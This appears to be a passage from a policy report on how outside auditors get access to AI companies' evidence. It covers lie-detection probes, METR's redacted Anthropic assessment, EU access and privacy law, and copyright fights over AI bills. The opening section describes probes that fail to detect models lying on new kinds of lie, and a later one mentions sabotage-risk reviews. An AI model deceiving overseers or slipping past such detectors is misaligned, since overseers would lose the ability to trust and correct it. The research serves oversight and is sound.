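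In a manipulation audit, a probe that saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data or computing power it had, because a swapped prediction looks just like a real one. The probe improved when it could see the model's numerical score, and improved again with the hidden layers closest to the output and closest to the input. This is a problem for regulators, because a company will probably be least willing to give deeper access to an auditor who suspects it of cheating.

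With full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used to train them but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new test, models changed their usual answer when a user stated a harmful purpose. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance on this test, and giving them access to hidden layers made them slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details specific to the training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie.

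The lie-detection results suggest a possible compromise. Nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, so a company could share readings from that layer and keep the rest of the model secret. But that layer alone may not be enough, because the layer closest to the input was also useful in the manipulation results.

These tasks were also much simpler than most frontier safety audits. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the language models lied mostly because they had been instructed to. Computing power referred only to the size of the probe, not to the computing an evaluator needs to run an AI agent through thousands of long tasks. The experiment did not test access to weights, training data or internal documents. An auditor can't use extra queries to find out how fast a company's research is progressing, for example, because the model doesn't contain that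 information.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026, METR investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than safeguards or regulators can adapt.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff on the project for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw figures on different stages of training and the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

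METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that some redactions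 were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore can't tell whether they would have reached METR's conclusion.

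Outsiders can examine METR's benchmark estimate more closely. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

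Outsiders can test released models, but Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models' scores are included. Sceptical readers can question METR's method and compare its range of results, but they have to trust Anthropic and METR about the most important scores.

### A sentence missing from the public version

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading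 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Trade secrecy is a weak explanation for this omission, because a competitor can't copy a training method from the statement that the true figure might be above two. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but without the private version, outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was or how uncertain the company was about it.

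METR hasn't always examined what Anthropic leaves out. When METR reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, it read the unredacted text and discussed the redactions in the public version. By contrast, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a February 2026 risk report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions in that report, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude the evidence. A review limited to redactions doesn't cover information a company never wrote into the document, and neither does California's rule on explaining redactions.

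### Was this commercial secrecy or safety?

Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A month earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had distinguished information that malicious actors could use from commercially sensitive information, "like compute or training information". The removed evidence seems closer to the second kind. When a parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also accelerate other developers.

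Commercial and safety motives would lead to many of the same redactions. If Anthropic has found a way to double the pace of its research, publishing the method would cost the company money by helping competitors catch up. It would also make more companies move faster, which Anthropic considers dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier".

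But secrecy has a safety drawback too. Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Legislators considering such a limit would want to know how fast this self-improvement is going and what might slow it down, and the redacted evidence is relevant to both.

The two motives are easier to tell apart when someone who does not build AI asks for the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. White refused on 4 December, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out sharing it in confidence with a committee of Parliament.

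The safety argument mostly doesn't apply to Byrne's second request. A parliamentary committee doesn't train models, so giving it the report would help other developers only if somebody leaked or stole it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about that, but White's letter did not mention the committee's security. Byrne thought the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

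Anthropic probably had both motives. Nobody outside the company and METR can tell how many redactions safety alone would justify, because they can't see what was removed. A Commons committee can order a company to produce documents but has little practical power to enforce the order. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

### Access that regulators can compel

The EU's own regulator, the European Commission, does not need a company's consent to get access. When it demands documents or other information under Article 91 of the AI Act, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

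Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The Commission must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Any outside experts it appoints have the same duty of confidentiality as its officials.

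Besides APIs and source code, Article 92 mentions "further appropriate technical means and tools". That phrase is probably broad enough to cover hidden reasoning, activations and weights, though a provider might dispute that. Neither article mentions interviewing staff, which METR did at Anthropic by agreement. The articles also don't require the Commission to publish what it finds. The EU's approach therefore reduces a company's control over what an examiner sees, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more.

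Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have independent evaluators, whom they choose, test their models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives independent researchers a stronger position than the AI Act does. Article 40 includes a procedure for resolving secrecy claims, which the AI Act lacks. The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and does not cover AI models as such.

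Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request.

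The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the same purpose, rather than simply refuse. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Recital 97 adds that a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal to provide data the research needs.

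If AI audits had a similar procedure, Anthropic would have to propose a substitute for each piece of evidence it wanted to withhold. An official who could see both the secret and the reason for the request might accept an aggregated figure or a confidential reading.

The EU adopted the law in October 2022, but researchers could not apply under this Article 40 procedure until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Another part of Article 40, which gives researchers access to public data, applied earlier and led to disputes. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

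Secrecy claims over public posts are weak, so these cases are poor evidence of how coordinators would treat a real trade secret. But they do suggest that researchers may not get usable data until a regulator enforces their right to it.

### How auditors can examine secrets without publishing them

Most methods for giving auditors access while protecting secrets come from other industries. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. For AI, they suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, at the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. But the rest of the team then has to rely on colleagues who can't fully explain their reasoning.

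Anthropic uses a version of this arrangement. In October 2026 it announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Working there lets evaluators follow up on a surprising document or conversation, while Anthropic can keep sensitive files from leaving its systems. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

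Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. An auditor might, for example, have a model search a company's internal messages for decisions to override a safety rule and report how many it found. The auditor would need to know that the model had searched all the messages and hadn't missed or misread any. If the company supplied both the messages and the model, the auditor would be relying heavily on the company it was auditing.

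Companies can also limit how long auditors have access. A shorter visit gives fewer opportunities for a leak, but it also gives auditors less time to discover that they began with the wrong questions. METR had six days at OpenAI but eleven weeks at Anthropic.

Companies can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR. Brundage and colleagues favour bringing in several organisations when one lacks the necessary expertise, but warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. For example, if a company tested a model with different safeguards from the one it released, an auditor who saw only the test results and another who saw only the security system might both be satisfied, and neither would discover the difference.

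Auditors can also write separate private and public reports. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read their hidden reasoning and gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. METR's Anthropic assessment included a public report, and Byrne was in effect asking for a full, restricted one as well.

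Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance. The best current AI audits reach only the first. The report recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The report's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two evaluators that would have more work if companies followed its advice. Even so, its account of how little outsiders can currently verify is consistent with the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic set.

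### The cost of depending on consent

All these methods protect a company's secrets after it has agreed to an audit, but it can also refuse. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A month later, it gave METR some of the deepest access any developer has allowed. A voluntary system allows both outcomes because the developer chooses its evaluators.

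Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to accept narrow questions or soften its criticism, even if it takes no money from the developer. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold is some evidence that this pressure hasn't silenced METR. But readers can't tell which investigations never happened because an evaluator rejected the terms.

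Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that secrecy would be a problem even if auditors were completely independent. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for auditors to apply settled standards. Researchers develop standards by examining one another's evidence, which they can't do if they have to accept an expert's private judgment. On this view, even an honest redaction slows the work that would make later audits more reliable.

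Financial audits show how readers can trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. Investors don't see an accounting firm's working papers, but the firm follows published standards. In the United States, a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, can inspect the papers and penalise poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such a body could read what Anthropic removed from METR's report and tell the public whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions, without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

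## When does privacy law restrict safety testing and reporting, and when does it support them?

Auditors sometimes ask to see private information about people who aren't involved in the audit. An evaluator studying how people misuse a chatbot may need to read users' conversations. Anyone testing a hiring tool for racial bias needs to know the applicants' race, and an incident investigator may want a victim's messages. Although a company can choose to disclose its own trade secrets, it can't waive its customers' privacy rights.

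In the EU, those rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act does not generally override. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but kept this principle. There are only two exceptions, a provision on bias testing and one on "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of new systems. Any other safety test or report that uses personal data must follow the GDPR's ordinary rules.

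### An auditor asks for misuse logs

Suppose an auditor wants to know how well a chatbot's filter catches people seeking help with biological weapons. The chatbot had 10 million conversations last month. The filter flagged 5,000 of them, including 800 real attempts, and missed another 200. The auditor doesn't know how many it missed, so she asks for the logs. Three GDPR rules affect whether she can get them.

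Under purpose limitation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The provider kept these conversations to run its service and detect abuse. Checking whether the detection works is closely related to those purposes, so the provider has a good argument for letting the auditor use the conversations to do so. The argument for letting the auditor also study users' political opinions would be much weaker.

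Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. This is manageable for the 5,000 flagged conversations. The provider can remove names and account details, and the auditor can read the rest to see how often the filter was right. The 200 missed attempts are harder to find because they are scattered among 9,995,000 conversations that the filter did not flag. The auditor would have to read about 50,000 of those, on average, for each missed attempt:

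9,995,000 ÷ 200 ≈ 50,000

Almost all of them would come from people asking about recipes, homework or a rash. The auditor could instead send the chatbot her own disguised requests. That would involve nobody's personal data, but it would test only the disguises she had thought of.

The GDPR also gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these as data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, plus genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. A company may process them only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. A random sample of 50,000 conversations would contain a lot of health information. The AI Act has an exception for bias testing but none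 for misuse audits.

The auditor would probably get overall counts, the flagged conversations without names, and perhaps a small de-identified sample of the others, all to be read on the provider's premises. She could then measure the filter's false alarms well but would have only a poor estimate of its misses, which matter more for safety. A regulator could get records more easily because a legal demand gives the provider a legal basis for handing them over, though it should still ask for no more than it needs.

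Incident reports cause less difficulty, because a developer can usually write California's brief reports without identifying anyone. Privacy law conflicts with reporting when a conversation is itself the evidence. The Omnibus, which also banned AI "nudification" tools, suggests in recital 12 that providers could track and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law", but it doesn't explain how.

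Recital 13 is more helpful to testers. It states that a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not prevent red-teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence. Legislators can allow for a sensitive test when they foresee the need.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

A city that uses AI to score permit applications can't check whether the system rejects more people from one ethnic group unless it knows which applicants belong to that group. Deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't prevent this bias, because a name or postcode can still indicate an applicant's ethnicity.

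The original AI Act dealt with this in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved its safeguards to a new Article 4a. A provider must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
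3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. It deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition matters most for outside audits, because it appears to stop a provider from giving the data to an independent auditor. The provider could still run the auditor's code itself. An auditor working under contract on the provider's behalf might not count as one of the "other parties", but the article leaves that open. The exception therefore helps companies test their own systems more than it helps outsiders check those tests.

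The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It extended the exception to deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) and to providers and deployers of systems and models that aren't high-risk. According to Recital 9, this is because a deployer's actions can also cause bias, and because a tool for assessing permit applications can shut people out of public services even if the Act does not class it as high-risk. The recital also says that providers should be able to start testing before their high-risk duties begin, which matters more now that the Omnibus has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Testing remains optional for everyone the extension covers.

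### The objections to wider bias testing

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that, in a joint opinion of January 2026, the two bodies accepted that undetected bias is a risk in its own right. They supported a wider exception in principle but wanted to limit it to situations where the possible harm from bias was "sufficiently serious" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

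The European Commission's proposal had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary and proportionate", according to Matheson's *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*. The two bodies also asked for the stricter test back, and for examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such data.

The privacy regulators got much of what they wanted. The final text requires strict necessity, and recital 9 gives the example of permits and licences. Article 4a limits the wider exception to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, though it doesn't expressly require the harm to be serious. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Parliament had proposed stricter conditions in line with the joint opinion. This is fairly good evidence that the regulators influenced the text. But the existing law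 also said "strictly necessary", so legislators who simply distrusted the change would have chosen the same wording.

Civil-society groups wanted the whole Omnibus rejected. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital-rights network EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and others, argues that pseudonymisation protects detailed personal data poorly because advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people. It also warns that systems that are not high-risk are exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements, so regulators would find it harder to notice a company misusing sensitive data while claiming to test for bias.

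The best reply is that leaving bias undetected also harms the people whom privacy law protects. In explaining this change in its briefing on the Omnibus, the European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people, wrote that biased AI can cause them "real harm" (EDF, 2026). The conditions also answer part of EDRi's objection, since a company can't use sensitive data if synthetic data would work, and pseudonymisation is only one of several safeguards. The oversight gap is harder to dismiss. A privacy regulator can ask for a company's records, but it first has to suspect a problem, and Article 4a does not require companies to publish their tests or the results.

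EDRi also feared that exceptions would accumulate. A separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, could allow developers to keep sensitive data in AI datasets when removing it would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. It was still going through the legislative process in July, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Such an exception would help developers whether or not they tested anything, so the need for bias testing does not justify it.

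### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The biggest public dispute over access to chatbot conversations arose from copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers and authors have brought related claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their work. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times hoped to find users getting around its paywall.

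The first dispute was over whether OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had asked it to delete. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused to order the company to preserve all its output logs and asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise those conversations. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations throughout the country and the world".

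By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve those conversations without an order. Wang (2025) then ordered the company, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Her two-page order did not analyse any particular privacy law. OpenAI opposed the order and says it later restored users' control over their chats.

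The second argument was over how many conversations the plaintiffs could see. OpenAI says the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a de-identified sample of 20 million. The plaintiffs accepted the sample but reserved the right to ask for more. In October, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it would find them partly by "n-gram matching", which looks for sequences of words shared with the plaintiffs' texts.

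Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November. She reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she thought users had enough protection because the sample had been cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million and de-identified, and a protective order restricted what the parties could do with the evidence.

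District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded wiretaps, but Stein thought the privacy interests in that case were much greater, because ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence. His review was deferential, so he did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance. He held that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

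OpenAI complied, and says it masked personal information and imposed controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In the autumn, the two sides were still arguing about fair use.

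The safeguards do not remove the risk to users. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* disputes that anonymisation can keep such conversations private. People can identify themselves by describing their job, town and illness, and software that deletes names may leave those details in place. Data Privacy and Security Insider likewise advises companies to treat de-identification as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee.

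Even so, the plaintiffs obtained a very large sample that the company had not filtered for relevance, which the auditor in the earlier example could not get. They wanted it for a similar reason. When a company runs the search and hands over only the matches, the other side can't tell what the search missed. Safety researchers likewise can't tell what a company's misuse filters miss, and they rarely have a court order requiring the company to provide an unfiltered sample.

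The case shows that a company can assemble and de-identify 20 million conversations for outsiders when it has to. Anthropic had agreed to produce five million in its own litigation, which both Wang and the Times cited against OpenAI. But the lesson for safety is narrow, because the plaintiffs' power to demand relevant evidence came from their lawsuit. Wang's orders give no access to anyone outside the litigation, and the protective order limits what the lawyers and experts inside it can do with the logs. An expert who came across a dangerous answer while looking for copied articles could not simply publish it. The case also arose under American rules of evidence, so it doesn't show that a European auditor could get the same sample under the GDPR.

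### Using privacy law to challenge secrecy

Privacy law can also force a company to explain its automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the courts called CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal, and said that trade secrecy prevented it from telling her more.

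In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU decided two questions, the first of which was what counts as an explanation. The Court held that CK could demand a clear account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The company didn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, and it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that two more years at the same address would have raised her score above the threshold.

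The second question was what happens when a company claims that the explanation contains a trade secret. The Court started from the principle that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including trade secrecy. But under the GDPR's recitals, this balancing should not result in "a refusal to provide all information". The Court extended the approach of an earlier judgment, which had allowed national courts to examine other people's personal data to decide how much of it an opposing party should see. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the privacy regulator or a court, which decides how much the individual may learn.

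The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's personal data, so a company can't automatically refuse to provide it by citing their privacy. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a member state may not decide the result of the balancing in advance.

AI auditors lack a check like this. Anthropic decided for itself what to remove from METR's report, whereas Dun & Bradstreet has to let an official examine its claim. But the ruling depends on a person's right to information about her own data when an automated decision significantly affects her. A researcher who asks how a developer tests for biological risks has no such right, and the answer may involve no personal data. The explanation also goes to the individual, not the public. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the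 right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and an added burden on regulators.

Privacy regulators have also supported public disclosure more directly. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have let providers stay out of the EU's public database of AI systems if their system fell into a high-risk category but they decided it wasn't high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage companies to claim the exemption to avoid scrutiny. The final law kept the duty to register but, according to EDRi, no longer requires the public entry to include the provider's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. EDRi and its allies had also campaigned against this change, so the privacy regulators can't take sole credit for stopping it.

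### Legal bars and mere objections

The fourth condition of Article 4a, which restricts who may see sensitive data in a bias test, is the clearest legal bar to outside scrutiny in these examples. Before the Omnibus, the GDPR also restricted such tests by deployers and by developers of lower-risk systems, because the AI Act's exception didn't cover them. They could still have asked people for explicit consent, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, which makes the results less reliable. Nobody has published a count of the tests companies abandoned for this reason.

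OpenAI's objection is different because the court ordered it to preserve and produce the logs even though it had invoked privacy laws. Its concern for users may well have been sincere, but it also had an interest in keeping evidence from an opponent. Privacy did affect the outcome, since the plaintiffs received a de-identified sample under strict controls rather than 1.4 billion raw conversations. Microsoft also cited personal-information laws in its data summary for Phi-4, but with less justification, since those laws would hardly have prevented it from answering whether it had used public data.

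Privacy should seldom justify leaving something out of a published safety framework, because a framework describes tests and procedures and need not mention any user. It is a more serious obstacle to audits of real use, such as the search for misuse attempts that were missed.

There is little evidence about how often the GDPR stops safety audits. When a company refuses an audit in private negotiations, there is no ruling to examine, and outsiders can't tell whether the GDPR required the refusal or the company used the law as an excuse. According to Reed Smith, the EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. The guidelines could settle whether an auditor working for a provider is one of Article 4a's "other parties", and which safeguards would let an evaluator read conversations that a filter didn't flag.

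## How have copyright disputes delayed, blocked or protected other AI rules?

A copyright dispute can affect a whole bill, whereas privacy law usually affects one audit or one request for data at a time. In Britain, ministers postponed a promised AI safety law while fighting the House of Lords over copyright. In the US Congress, a senator's concern for musicians helped save state AI safety laws unrelated to music.

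### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

Labour won the 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. This would have been a safety transparency duty, which ministers planned to create with a short, narrow bill.

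In June 2025 the UK government dropped its earlier plan for AI legislation. TechMarketView's *UK government delays AI regulation* (2025) reported that the government had delayed legislation by at least a year in favour of a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright.

The copyright dispute had begun with a consultation that closed in February 2025. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists the consultation's four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence for all training, allow data mining broadly, or allow it unless the rightsholder opts out, with some transparency about what developers use. The government at first preferred the opt-out.

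Meanwhile, Beeban Kidron, an independent peer and former film producer, tried to add a disclosure duty to a bill on other uses of data that was passing through Parliament. The Lords and the Commons sent the bill back and forth for weeks, and each version of the duty required less than the last.

| Date in 2025 | What the text would have required |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI companies disclose the copyright material they trained on, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces this |
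| 19 May | A similar duty, but "may" replaces "must" and the specific enforcement requirements go |
| 2 June | Ministers give Parliament their view on copyright infringement by AI developers, and bring forward a draft bill on transparency |
| 11 June (final) | The government publishes an economic impact assessment within nine months |

BCLP's *AI and Copyright* describes the first version of Kidron's amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Commons rejected it because it might oblige the government to spend public money on enforcement, and Kidron reworded it to meet that objection, according to the magazine publishers' association PPA (2025). The Lords backed the new wording by 287 votes to 118. PYMNTS, a business news site, noted that their majority had grown with each vote. The Lords defeated the government again on 2 June, by 242 votes to 116 (UK Parliament, *Data (Use and Access)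 Bill*, 2025).

Two days later a minister warned peers that if they kept insisting, the entire bill could fail, along with unrelated measures such as help for bereaved parents seeking their children's data (debate in Westminster Brief). The Lords gave way the following week. In return they got mainly the impact assessment, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025).

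Kidron's amendments would have served rightsholders. They covered which works a developer had used, but not what its models could do or how it had tested them.

### Did copyright cause the delay?

The timing suggests that the copyright dispute contributed to the postponement, which was reported in the last days of the fight in the Lords. Ministers had promised to deal with transparency about training data in separate legislation, and Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright* quoted their objection to acting in a "piecemeal" fashion. Together, these positions gave the government a reason to prefer one large bill to two small ones.

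The government never published the short bill, so the usual comparison of drafts isn't possible. The Guardian also reported another reason for the delay in February 2025, before the Lords' revolt reached its height. It said ministers were holding the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI regulation.

Later events make copyright look less like the main cause. The government published its copyright report in March 2026, as the nine months ran out, but the report did not settle the question. The law firm Wiggin says British law still does not require developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, and that the government proposed to develop best practice first and consider legislation later. A Lords committee had recommended a mandatory transparency framework less than two weeks before the report came out, according to LexBlog.

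In August the government said, in reply to Phelan's public petition *Protect creators' rights*, that it was still considering a statutory duty. It added that creative industries wanted more transparency but that people disagreed about what developers should disclose.

By October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, responded that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training on unlicensed works can expose a developer to a lawsuit, but the law does not forbid training a model.

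Even if Narayan were right, copyright would be a poor substitute for a safety law. It would not stop a company from training a dangerous model on licensed text, and it does little to restrict models trained abroad, which Britons mostly use. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, it had to drop its training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

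In 2025 the government treated unsettled copyright law as a reason to wait, and in 2026 a minister cited existing copyright law as a reason not to legislate. Because these opposite arguments both supported inaction, copyright was probably, at least in part, a justification for inaction rather than the reason for it.

### Safety powers without a copyright settlement

The government soon showed it could separate the two subjects. On 12 October, the minister promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later, the government proposed adding AI powers to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

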